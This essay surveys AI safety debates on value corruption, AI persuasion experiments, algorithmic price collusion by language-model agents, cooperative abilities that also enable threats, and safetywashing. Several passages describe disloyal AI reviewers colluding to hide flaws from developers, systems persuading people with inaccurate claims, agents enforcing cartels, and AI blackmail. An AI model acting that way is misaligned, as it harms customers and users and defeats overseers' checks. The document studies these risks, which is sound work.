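A loyal system might misunderstand what people value. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term risks of AI, worries that it could also change those values for the worse. In a discussion with Christiano, Dai pointed out that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training data, and saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust.

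AI could give people too much power too quickly. Someone whose moral habits formed among neighbours and colleagues may have no sensible view on how to redesign a species. Dai compares this to the saying that power corrupts. AI could also create options that are irresistible to some parts of human motivation, such as much more addictive video games and social media. And a system might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps while sincerely trying to help a user with an ethical question.

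Dai adds that a system looking for ways to improve the world may in effect be looking for cases where human judgement fails. Suppose people judge 999 out of 1,000 proposals correctly and greatly overrate the other one, which is terrible. A system that presents the highest-rated proposal will present that one, even though the system is intent-aligned.

Dai thought the existential risk from this kind of corruption was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% under certain assumptions about when superhuman AI arrives. Dai gave no calculation for these figures and admitted not knowing how to argue for them.

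Christiano preferred to say that society's values will change over time and that people have preferences about how they change. He agreed that the problem is important but thought the case for a large risk depends on several uncertain steps. Human values would have to be very sensitive to new conditions, and people would have to have reason to regret the changes. AI would also have to speed up those changes more than it speeds up research on preventing them, which he thought might be about 50% likely.

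He also suggested a remedy that depends on alignment. Aligned systems would look after people's resources while those people reflected at their own pace, away from the pressures of competition. People would take control once they were ready. In the extreme version, a person reflects in isolation. The plan might protect people from addictive products and sudden power, but it would protect them less from bad arguments, which they could still come up with themselves or hear from a system that was trying to help.

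Christiano thought the main obstacle in practice was that most people don't care much about how their values change. Dai thought this indifference could help, because if users don't care, AI designers will have more influence over how users' values develop, and a small number of designers are easier to persuade than everybody else.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. People could widen its responsibilities gradually and be very cautious about approving anything drastic. Dai replied that actually helping is much harder than wanting to help, and that even "high-impact" and "reversible" depend on what people value. For example, a drug that removes grief looks reversible because anyone could stop taking it, but after a year perhaps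 nobody would want to. Whether that counts as irreversible damage depends on whether grief was worth keeping.

Shah was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation by other AI systems. This takes great competence, which a system under attack can't acquire slowly. He thought the problem was further away and therefore less urgent, but Dai disagreed that it was less urgent.

### Would better moral reasoning help?

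Dai wants AI systems to be at least as helpful with philosophical questions as with technical ones. Before using a powerful new technology, someone could ask an AI whether the technology was likely to corrupt them and how to prevent that. They could also ask whether an argument that had just impressed them was sound or manipulative. Christiano also saw promise in improving AI's relative ability at such questions. The approaches he favoured include dividing a hard question into smaller ones and having AI systems debate each other.

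Good moral reasoning is hard to distinguish from eloquence. Mathematicians can check each step of a system's proof, but moral philosophy has no comparable procedure that everyone accepts. A system that learned moral reasoning from people's approval of its arguments might learn only what convinces them, which is the ability Dai fears.

Philosophers also disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Dai objected that Christiano's talk of preferences about changing values seems to assume there are no such answers. Suppose a user wants help finding their true values through a particular programme of study. If moral truths exist, a competent system could warn that the programme is likely to lead the user away from them. If they don't, the system might only be able to check whether the user really wants to reflect in that way. Christiano didn't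 think this made much difference to designers, because people can also want their values to converge on the truth.

Progress on these questions may depend more on the people in charge than on the philosophy. Shah thought that if those people agreed the questions needed solving, a well-motivated system could help them by raising arguments they hadn't considered. If they didn't agree, he was very pessimistic that the system would do this against their wishes.

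### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems can already persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

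The researchers took several steps to make the human side strong. They ran a tournament with 1,154 people to find the most persuasive members of the public, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The elite debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

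| Persuader | Average shift compared with the neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

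The advantage also held for donations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive.

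This complicates the idea that AI persuades people by understanding them unusually well. The systems followed instructions to provide information, and people who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. A system with a crude understanding of psychology could therefore be very persuasive, and one that understood each listener deeply might be even more so.

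The results partly support Dai's worry about wrong but persuasive arguments, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. But the experiments concerned policy opinions and a small donation, which are much easier to change than basic values. AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. One conversation may do little lasting damage, but many people talk to AI systems every day.

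### The case for modelling people less

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that safety researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people at all. They imagine asking an AGI to design a city's transport network. Its developers test it on invented cities and approve of the results. If the system has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good probably is good. But a design from a system with a detailed model of what people approve of may look good because the system has learned to produce designs that win approval.

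Suppose 100 out of 1,000 possible designs are good, and all of these look good to reviewers. If 5% of the 900 bad designs also look good, 145 designs pass review and 69% are good. If a system has learned to make bad designs attractive, so that half of them pass, 550 designs pass and only 18% are good. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is now much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to students who study past exams instead of the subject, so their marks are a worse measure of what they know.

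Their other main concern is mistakes in building the system. A bug that reverses a system's goal does less harm if the goal is to solve puzzles than if it is to satisfy human preferences. A system that models people well enough to help them needs only a small change to manipulate them. And if it accurately represents what people value, others can threaten those things to influence it, the problem surrogate goals are meant to address.

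Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't clear how to make an AI system useful without any model of people, since human preferences determine what counts as, for example, a good transport network. Even a set of puzzles contains traces of its designer. Precise instructions tend to leave out something people care about, which is one reason researchers want systems that can work out what their users mean. Kumar and Garrabrant present their arguments as reasons for caution and don't claim they are decisive.

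In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading general systems learn from enormous amounts of human text, so developers can no longer easily keep knowledge of people out of them. They can still do so for narrower systems that design materials or check proofs. But the persuasion experiments suggest that a system without knowledge of psychology could still be persuasive if it could produce claims, true or false, much faster than people can check them.

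### Understanding without manipulation

A system that knows about a mistake can correct it or exploit it. Mara's assistant could use its knowledge of the fixed-pie error to show her that the port is a good deal. The other country's system could use the same knowledge to persuade her to accept a bad deal, by feigning reluctance over terms its country wants. Mara's assistant would have to understand this trick to warn her about it, so removing all knowledge of manipulation would also remove a defence against it.

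Developers could instead divide the work between two systems. One would ask Mara fixed questions and pass on only her country's priorities. The other would negotiate without access to her psychological profile or a record of which messages had changed her mind. This would make it harder for either system to learn how to influence her. But the second system could not easily explain her error to her, and the priorities would still be valuable to a rival who stole them.

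Limits on speed and length are simpler, and Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that such limits can remove AI's advantage over the best human persuaders. But they might make the system less useful to someone who wants a full explanation, and a campaign that uses AI to win votes has no reason to accept them unless it is required to.

An independent checker could catch inaccurate claims, which participants in the experiments could not do for themselves. By Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning, the checker should know the subject but know as little as possible about what its users find convincing. It could catch a false statistic, but not a selection of true ones that omitted all the opposing evidence.

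Researchers could test whether such measures work by having the same system argue for true conclusions and for false ones, then comparing how far people's beliefs shift. If people shift 10 points towards the truth and 10 points towards falsehoods, they are relying entirely on the system's honesty. If a safeguard reduces the shift towards falsehoods to 2 points and leaves the shift towards the truth at 10, people can still learn from the system and are much harder to mislead. The test is easiest for questions with known answers, such as whether a port is silting up. It would be much harder to apply to the moral arguments that worry Dai, because researchers would first have to agree on which conclusions are false.

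## When the same ability raises risk

Like knowledge of psychology, the ability to cooperate can do harm. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), who support research on this ability, name three dangers in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. The abilities they use to reach agreements may also help them make threats. And they may learn to cooperate largely by competing, which could also make them better at fighting.

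### A good deal for everyone at the table

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market to show how outsiders can lose. Four sellers each offer a product that costs 1 to make. If they compete, each charges about 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round, but if they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. The higher price is a Pareto improvement for the sellers, but their customers pay 54% more, and the share who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%. By the standard formula for this kind of demand, the customers together lose about 0.66 per round, while the sellers together gain about 0.48.

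Each seller is tempted to cheat because cutting its price to 1.50 would earn it 0.34 that round, leaving the others with 0.08 each. If the others respond by competing from then on, the cheat gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round, so it is worse off after two rounds of punishment. To deter cheating, the sellers need to be able to notice it and make a believable threat to punish it. The same abilities could stop North and South from overfishing their bay.

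Intent alignment doesn't protect the customers. A pricing agent that helps to keep prices high may be doing exactly what its principal wants.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines *AI collusion* as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This includes cases the law may not cover, such as cooperation between agents that never communicate and weren't designed to collude. It also includes systems that share a goal people don't want them to pursue. Outsiders can be harmed even without any agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers.

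Collusion also threatens the many AI safety plans that use one system to check another, because these plans work only if the two don't cooperate. Suppose two disloyal systems review each other's software, and each has hidden a flaw in its own. Each values keeping its flaw at 3, and the developer offers a reward worth 2 for reporting the other's. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each system does better by reporting, so the developer learns of both flaws.

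The developer has deliberately put the systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they could inspect each other and make a binding promise to stay silent, they would escape the dilemma, and both flaws would remain. If both systems wanted both flaws to remain and cared little about the payment, they would stay silent even without the promise.

Hundreds of OpenAI agents have already worked together against an outsider, in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident.

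### Whether pricing agents really collude

Some of the evidence comes from real prices at German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 version of a study which found that margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose by 28% where two stations competed. According to Lee, the 2024 version found that margins rose only when both stations used such software.

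Language models can reach high prices without any special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two agents to maximise their long-term profit in a market like Lee's. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination, but their prices soon rose above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. Agents whose instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit earned almost as much as a monopolist would, while those told that a lower price could increase sales charged less, though still more than the competitive price. A later version of the paper reports that the findings hold for GPT-5.2.

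Lee gave each of the four sellers one of four cheap models, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and ran every mix 20 times. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. Sellers using GPT-5 Nano captured none, because their prices drifted above a monopolist's.

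Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini tended to raise the price, and Claude and DeepSeek then charged slightly less and earned more than Gemini. A regulator who fined whichever seller raised the price first would miss the sellers that profited most.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences between agents do make collusion harder. Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. That markup fell to 10% if one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% if one had less data on its competitor's past prices. The number of sellers also mattered. The markup rose from 22% with two sellers to 36% with three, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. But four Claude agents still colluded in Lee's market, so having more sellers doesn't reliably protect customers.

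High prices do not prove collusion, however. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members would punish a cheat, which prices alone cannot show. To test for this, they copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the cut takes one of them to 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut. A rival maximising only its current profit would match 29–44% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

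Tran and Yu tested nine kinds of pricing agent that they prompted but did not train, and only one punished cheating. That agent used GPT-5.2 and matched a 10% price cut almost exactly. Other agents reached high prices through crude rules, such as sticking to familiar numbers even when the currency changed. Most of those that wrote about price wars never started one, so an agent's notes are a poor guide to whether it would punish cheating.

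Customers pay the same high price whether a crude rule or a real cartel causes it. Better reasoning might correct the rule and lower the price, but it could make the cartel more stable.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the agents did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so a ban may work only for some models or markets.

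### Agreements and threats use the same abilities

Suppose a hospital's AI system tells a supplier which of ten medicines its patients can't do without. When stocks run low, the supplier can deliver that medicine first, which helps both sides. But when the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier also knows which medicine to threaten to withhold.

Dafoe and colleagues describe the same problem for other abilities. An agent that can make honest messages convincing may also be able to make lies convincing. A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible, and even a partial improvement in the ability to commit can increase the damage from threats. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems could blackmail people with secrets gathered through surveillance, or hack another AI system to limit what it can do.

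Taking these abilities away would also remove some defences. The target of a threat can use a commitment device to bind itself never to give in. Many good agreements also depend on coercion, since people who sign a contract accept that a court may punish them for breaking it.

Dafoe and colleagues hope that if everyone gets better at coercion, the effects will largely cancel out, as when two chess players both improve. Transfers do cancel out. If A and B each extract 10 from the other, neither gains. But the losses from carrying out failed threats add up. If one threat in ten fails and carrying it out destroys 60, each threat destroys 6 on average, whether A or B makes it.

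Dafoe and colleagues concede that their argument is most convincing when coercion only moves wealth around. They rely on deterrence to address destructive threats, and point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been cautious towards each other. That caution depends on both sides being able to retaliate. An AI system that suddenly gained a large lead might not have to fear retaliation.

They also suggest that some kinds of communication favour cooperation. An agent can ignore non-binding messages if listening to them doesn't benefit it. This protects people only weakly, because participants in the persuasion experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

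### What agents learn from cheats

Tran and Yu's training experiments give a concrete case of the third danger. They trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals:

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Did it punish cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | To add a fixed amount to its costs | No |
| A program that copied the model's last price | To keep its price near the monopoly level | No |
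| A program that undercut it | To match price cuts | Yes, in 4 of 9 training runs |

The researchers then paired trained models with their own copies. Models from the second and third rows could earn the same cartel profits, but only those from the third row could defend them. The defence was weak, because a cheating model still gained from cutting its price by up to 5% and lost only from larger cuts.

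A model trained only with a cooperative partner had no defence against a cheat. In the bay, a similar agent might keep limiting its catch while a newcomer took the fish. Training against a cheat gave the model a way to protect cooperation, but the same method could enforce a cartel. More broadly, Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups drove much of the evolution of cooperation, so it may be hard to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to compete and coerce.

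Designers may still have some control over what agents learn. None of the models learned to start the costly price war that would have deterred the undercutting program, because they rarely tried it. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the model learned them, but mostly only for situations like those in which they had been forced. Keeping a tactic out of training may be less effective with larger models, which start with much more knowledge. GPT-5.2, for example, matched price cuts without any extra training.

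### Choosing which abilities to bring forward

Dafoe and colleagues still expect large, widely shared improvements in cooperation to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, that harm to outsiders is a secondary effect, and that history has favoured larger cooperating groups, from tribes to modern states. But in Lee's market the customers, who are outsiders, lose more than the cooperating sellers gain, and larger states have also fought larger wars.

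Differential development is more selective because it brings forward only the abilities that reduce risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) credits the idea of improving safety differentially to a 2002 paper on existential risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

To apply this policy to a cooperative ability, a funder could ask who would gain from it, including people outside the deal, and whether it would help threats as much as agreements. The funder could also ask whether the ability works only if all parties consent, since the target of a threat would refuse. Finally, it could ask whether companies would build the ability equally early without the funder's help.

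| Ability | Who gains? | Does it help threats as much as agreements? | Does it need all parties' consent? | Would it be built anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment by one party | Often whoever commits first | Yes | No | Probably, in simple forms |
| Commitment that all parties sign | The signatories, perhaps at outsiders' expense | No | Yes | For trade, yes; for rival AI systems, less likely |
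| Disclosure on agreed conditions | Usually both sides, but not a party that was hiding weakness | Less, if the conditions rule out misuse | Yes | Business audits, yes; inspection of rival AI systems, less likely |
| Modelling other minds | Whoever does it better | Yes | No | Yes, for sales, advertising and assistants |
| Mediation | The parties that accept the result | Little, if the mediator keeps secrets | Yes | For business disputes, yes; for armed rivals, less likely |

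Agreements that everyone must sign do better than commitments that one side can make alone, a difference Dafoe and colleagues also suggest. Modelling other minds does worst, because one side can do it without the others' consent, it helps with making threats, and companies already have plenty of reason to improve it. Research on it may still be worthwhile for defence.

Consent protects only the people who are asked for it. Every seller in a cartel may gladly sign the contract, and a mediator could help them settle on a price, but their customers have no say. Disclosure can also harm outsiders. It helps governments keep a treaty when they can count each other's missiles, but it can also help companies keep a cartel when they can see each other's prices. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, collusion weakened when one seller had less data. They connect this result to the US Department of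 Justice's case against RealPage. The case targeted information sharing.

The same tool can serve a treaty or a cartel, so a funder has to consider where people will use it. A secure inspection system designed for weapons sites is less likely to enable price-fixing than a general service that lets any two companies verify each other's plans. A system for binding contracts would be safer if a competition authority could read the contracts.

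### Separating safety gains from general progress

Research meant to make AI safer may only make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call an increase in general capability that comes with safety research a *capabilities externality*. They think such increases can also have benefits, because a system that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents.

One proposal is for researchers to measure how much a method improves both the intended safety property and general capability. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score for finding mutually beneficial deals from 50 to 60, and its general reasoning score from 40 to 50. If ordinary models with a reasoning score of 50 typically score 59 at finding deals, only one of the ten points is a gain beyond general progress. If the reasoning score had stayed at 40, all ten points would count as such a gain.

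Hendrycks and Mazeika advise cautious researchers to avoid improving general capability at all, since many others are already working on it. Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities others develop.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety tests measure anything separate from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most, which explained about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and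 −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| It gives answers of the kind people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| It avoids ruthless behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Ren and colleagues found that capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and they treated correlations below 40% as low. More capable models knew more about morality but were more likely to flatter users. A developer could therefore engage in what they call *safetywashing*, by reporting a higher score for moral knowledge as progress on safety when it had only trained a larger model.

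Their results are also a warning for research on forecasting. On a test of general knowledge, models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, while a separate measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20%. A developer that reports a better Brier score may have built a model that answers more questions correctly but is no better calibrated.

### Is this a fair test for research on cooperation?

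Research on cooperative capabilities aims to make systems better at something, so it could easily fail these tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that models with greater general capability collaborated more successfully in malicious scenarios. The ability to reach good agreements also seems to increase with general capability. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between cooperation and capability, but their game depended heavily on whether agents were willing to help. A sceptic could conclude that research on bargaining ability is just ordinary capability research.

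A correlation across existing models shows only how abilities have developed so far, mostly without special effort to improve any one of them. Students who are good at mathematics are often good at physics, but a term of physics lessons will usually raise their physics marks more than their mathematics marks. Training a model to verify promises might likewise improve that skill much more than its general reasoning. Researchers can test this by comparing a model trained this way with an ordinary model of equal general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's method requires.

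It is fair to ask researchers to show such a gain, because Ren and colleagues found that people could not reliably guess which safety tests were distinct from capability. Demanding no increase in general capability at all is less fair. Suppose method X raises the share of disputes that agents settle from 50% to 70% and their general reasoning score by 2 points, without changing their success rate at extortion. Method Y raises settlements by the same amount and leaves general reasoning unchanged, but raises the success rate of extortion from 20% to 50%. Under the strictest version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, researchers would choose Y, although X is clearly safer.

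The same gap appears when researchers change the rules. When *CoopEval* let agents sign contracts, cooperation rose sharply with no increase in general capability, because the models were unchanged. But four sellers could use the same contracts to fix prices, and neither of Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements would include their customers' losses. Research on cooperation therefore also needs to measure how much a method helps agents threaten or collude. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts could provide part of that measurement.

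Researchers could also test an agent in two disputes with identical payoffs, such as the fishing companies' bay and a town where sellers hold back by charging high prices. An agent that holds back 90% of the time in the bay and 88% in the town has learned to cooperate with whoever it faces. One that holds back 85% of the time in the bay but only 10% in the town can distinguish protecting a shared resource from raising prices. The sellers would earn more with the first agent, so they may not choose the second unless a regulator makes them.

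## Would these abilities arrive anyway, and would alignment make them unnecessary?

An ability that is safe to develop is still not worth a safety researcher's time if companies would build it just as early by themselves, or if intent-aligned systems would manage without it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni answer this objection for conflict between AI systems in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) and the two essays that precede it.

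### The argument in premises

Their case for dedicated research has roughly this form:

The first premise is that advanced AI systems will not always avoid conflicts that destroy things people value, either because the conflict harms nothing the systems care about or because systems capable of fighting a destructive war are not always capable of avoiding one.

Premise 2 is that either intent alignment, together with the abilities that aligned systems would very likely have anyway, does not prevent every conflict that the principals would reject on reflection, or researchers can still make conflict less likely if alignment fails.

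Conclusion: Research aimed specifically at conflict can achieve something that alignment research and ordinary AI progress would not.

The second premise holds if either of its halves is true, and only the first half concerns aligned systems. The conclusion is also modest, since the Center on Long-Term Risk grants that alignment research may still be the better way to reduce conflict and expects informed critics to dispute how large the benefit is more than whether it is possible.

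Those disputes can be large. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophic AI conflict at 10%, thinks alignment would leave 30% of that risk in place, and expects dedicated research to remove 5% of what remains. By these estimates, the research would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. A colleague who accepts both premises but puts the first two figures at 1% and 3% would estimate a benefit a hundred times smaller.

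The argument is weaker for some other abilities. Customers pay for forecasts, so good forecasts of ordinary events will probably arrive without help from safety researchers, but conditional forecasts of rare disasters have fewer buyers. Companies also profit from predicting what people will choose, but much less from finding out what people would endorse on reflection.

Bargaining tools are harder to sell than forecasting tools. A government can buy a better forecaster on its own and benefit immediately, but a system for proving the government's strength to a rival is useless until the rival can read the proof, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it.

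### Will advanced systems cooperate by default?

Allan Dafoe named the *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*, the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. The reasoning is that a costly conflict is by definition worse for every party than some other outcome, so a system that is very good at achieving its goals has a reason to become good at avoiding such conflicts. If the hypothesis is true, general AI progress will produce the abilities to verify, promise and coordinate.

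Commercial incentives also favor developing these abilities, because customers want purchasing agents that can close deals. *CoopEval* measured an improvement in using mediators from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Flash, though the companies behind these models were mostly trying to build better general models.

But the hypothesis describes *sufficiently* advanced systems, and a war could happen before AI reaches that point. Suppose AI systems become able to start a devastating war 20 months before they can verify each other's promises, and the chance of war is 1% in each month of the gap. The chance of war over the whole gap is then about 18%. If general progress brings both abilities forward by six months, the gap and the risk stay the same. If dedicated research brings verification alone forward by eight months, the risk falls to about 11%.

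Someone who believes the hypothesis could reply that verification may come first, in which case there is no gap to close. Nobody has measured this. Clifton expects a gap mainly because competition in the early stages can make transparency risky, and because reading another advanced system may take a great deal of computing power. Both reasons are plausible, but neither establishes how long the gap would last.

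The commercial argument also applies to fewer of these abilities than it seems to. An agent that buys office furniture can rely on courts and payment companies, so its maker can sell it without solving how parties can trust each other when no court can enforce their agreements. Customers reward only the quality they can see. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people with the weaker agent did worse and didn't notice. A tendency to make reckless threats once in ten thousand negotiations would be even harder for customers to detect, so it would be less likely to hurt sales.

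Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, thought any sufficiently capable AI might automatically be good at coordination, but saw no guarantee of it. She added that if individual systems are imperfectly aligned, it may be better for them to be bad at coordinating. People who share that worry have reason to hope the super-cooperation hypothesis is false.

It also doesn't cover systems that like conflict. Better bargaining skills might not stop a system from fighting if developers had accidentally trained it to enjoy its rivals' losses. But such a system would clearly be misaligned, and the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that some of the remedies, such as better tools for interpreting a model's internals, are alignment research. The claim that alignment is insufficient therefore has to be based on systems with good motives.

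### When asking first is not enough

An aligned system should be trying to find out what its principal wants, and it has most reason to check before doing something irreversible, such as starting a war. Rohin Shah, who argued earlier for widening a system's responsibilities gradually, compares this to employment. Most employees have a good sense of what they may do on their own and what needs their manager's approval. A system would only have to recognise which actions a person would find crazy and ask before taking them, which doesn't require a perfect theory of which actions are high-impact.

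This is a strong objection, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's account incorporates it. For aligned systems to fight a war that their principals would reject, the systems must either lack some cooperative ability or misunderstand what their principals would give up for peace, and consultation must then fail to prevent the war.

Consulting the principal helps more with misunderstandings than with missing abilities. Suppose that in 10% of serious crises a system misunderstands its principal, and that in 20% it lacks an ability it needs, such as a way to prove its strength. If the two are independent, at least one occurs in 28% of crises. Asking might correct 90% of the misunderstandings. But a principal can't supply a missing proof, although they might decide to concede or to wait. If asking helps in only 30% of those cases, the share of crises that are dangerous for either reason falls from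 28% to about 15%, almost all of it due to missing abilities.

AI systems might often lack an ability because of a decision developers made years earlier. Suppose a government builds its military planning system on a design that no outsider can inspect. In a crisis, the system consults the government, which says it wants peace. The rival would accept a fair settlement if it could verify the government's strength, but replacing the design would take two years and the crisis will last a week. Consulting the government would have been useful when engineers chose the design, but the choice probably looked like a question of cost and speed then.

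Commitments can be hard to recognise for the same reason. A system that promises never to accept less than 60% of a disputed resource may regard this as a routine negotiating position. Shah's employee, who would ask before declaring war, may therefore take a position that makes war likely without asking.

A principal may also come to approve of something they would once have rejected. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines unendorsed conflict by what the principal would have endorsed on reflection *when the system was deployed*. A minister might take daily briefings from a loyal system whose arguments convince her, over several months, that backing down from any threat is a moral failure. When the system asks whether to fight, she says yes. The war is still unendorsed if she would have rejected it after careful reflection before the briefings began, even though the system asked her and obeyed.

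The definition is awkward here, because the minister may have learned something true in those months. Fixing the standard at deployment protects her from corruption, but it also treats some real changes of mind as corruption.

Wei Dai thinks that asking itself takes skill. He suggests viewing a person as a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful system can't safely ask such a person just any question. It has to break a difficult decision into smaller questions that the person can handle, then use the answers to work out what they would say about the whole. A system that did this badly could corrupt the person it was consulting, or draw the wrong conclusion about what they would approve. Shah again replied that people could be cautious and expand the system's responsibilities gradually.

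That reply works best when there is time. The Center's account includes catastrophes that leave overseers unable to stop a system from acting on a misunderstanding. Its example of a "flash war" between AI systems also suggests a conflict that could end before ministers could meet. A government could order its system to always wait for approval, but it might then lose to a rival that didn't wait.

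*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues mainly that AI systems will act too quickly for any process run by people to settle the disputes between them. Systems that faithfully serve different people will have conflicting intentions because people's intentions conflict, and without a way to settle the resulting disputes, they are likely to get out of control. The essay adds that no AI system could settle them either, since people would accept only a process that they had democratically endorsed.

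The essay's last step is too strong. People could democratically endorse an AI mediator, and participants in the Habermas Machine studies were willing to accept statements drafted by one. Conflicting intentions also don't have to end in war, since two systems with opposed aims can still prefer a settlement. The essay gives a good reason to doubt that alignment guarantees peace, but it doesn't show that alignment contributes little to it.

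The essay also claims that work on intent alignment draws resources away from aligning AI with society as a whole, and could make that task harder if intent-aligned systems arrive first. One reader replied that alignment with society matters but objected to dismissing intent alignment, citing surveys in which many people at AI safety organisations spread the risk over many scenarios. If they are right, each kind of work can reduce a different part of the risk.

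### Is motivation the urgent part?

Shah argues for putting motivation first. A system that is trying to help will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction than one that is trying to do something else. He allows for exceptions, such as a helpful system that builds an unaligned successor. He adds that getting motives right looks possible, because one person can sincerely try to help another even though nobody can write down the ideal behaviour for achieving another person's goals.

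He also expects small errors to matter less than they would if designers defined exactly what an AI system should do and then built a system that does it. A powerful system may pursue a slight error in that definition to a terrible result. A system with slightly flawed motives might still want its users to correct it, and so improve.

That reassurance probably does not extend to bargaining. Under Sourbut and colleagues' measures, two agents can score 0.99 for individual capability and still earn less than 1% of what they could have had. In a standoff, a mistake that looks minor from either side alone can cause enormous losses for both.

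Dai agreed that the division between motivation and competence is useful, but disagreed that it separates urgent problems from those that can wait. Helping people understand their own values and defending them against manipulation both fall on the competence side, and he thought both were crucial. He also worried that if "alignment" means only motivation, and researchers keep hearing that alignment is the urgent problem, they may never look at the competence problems. Christiano conceded part of this, saying that it is bad to use a definition to settle priorities without arguing for them.

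Christiano's own reasons were that he saw a more than one-in-three chance of clearly superhuman AI within roughly two decades, and thought misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value in those scenarios. Taking one third of 20% gives an expected loss of about 6.7% of the future's value, or roughly 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He guessed that work on how society's values change was about ten times less cost-effective.

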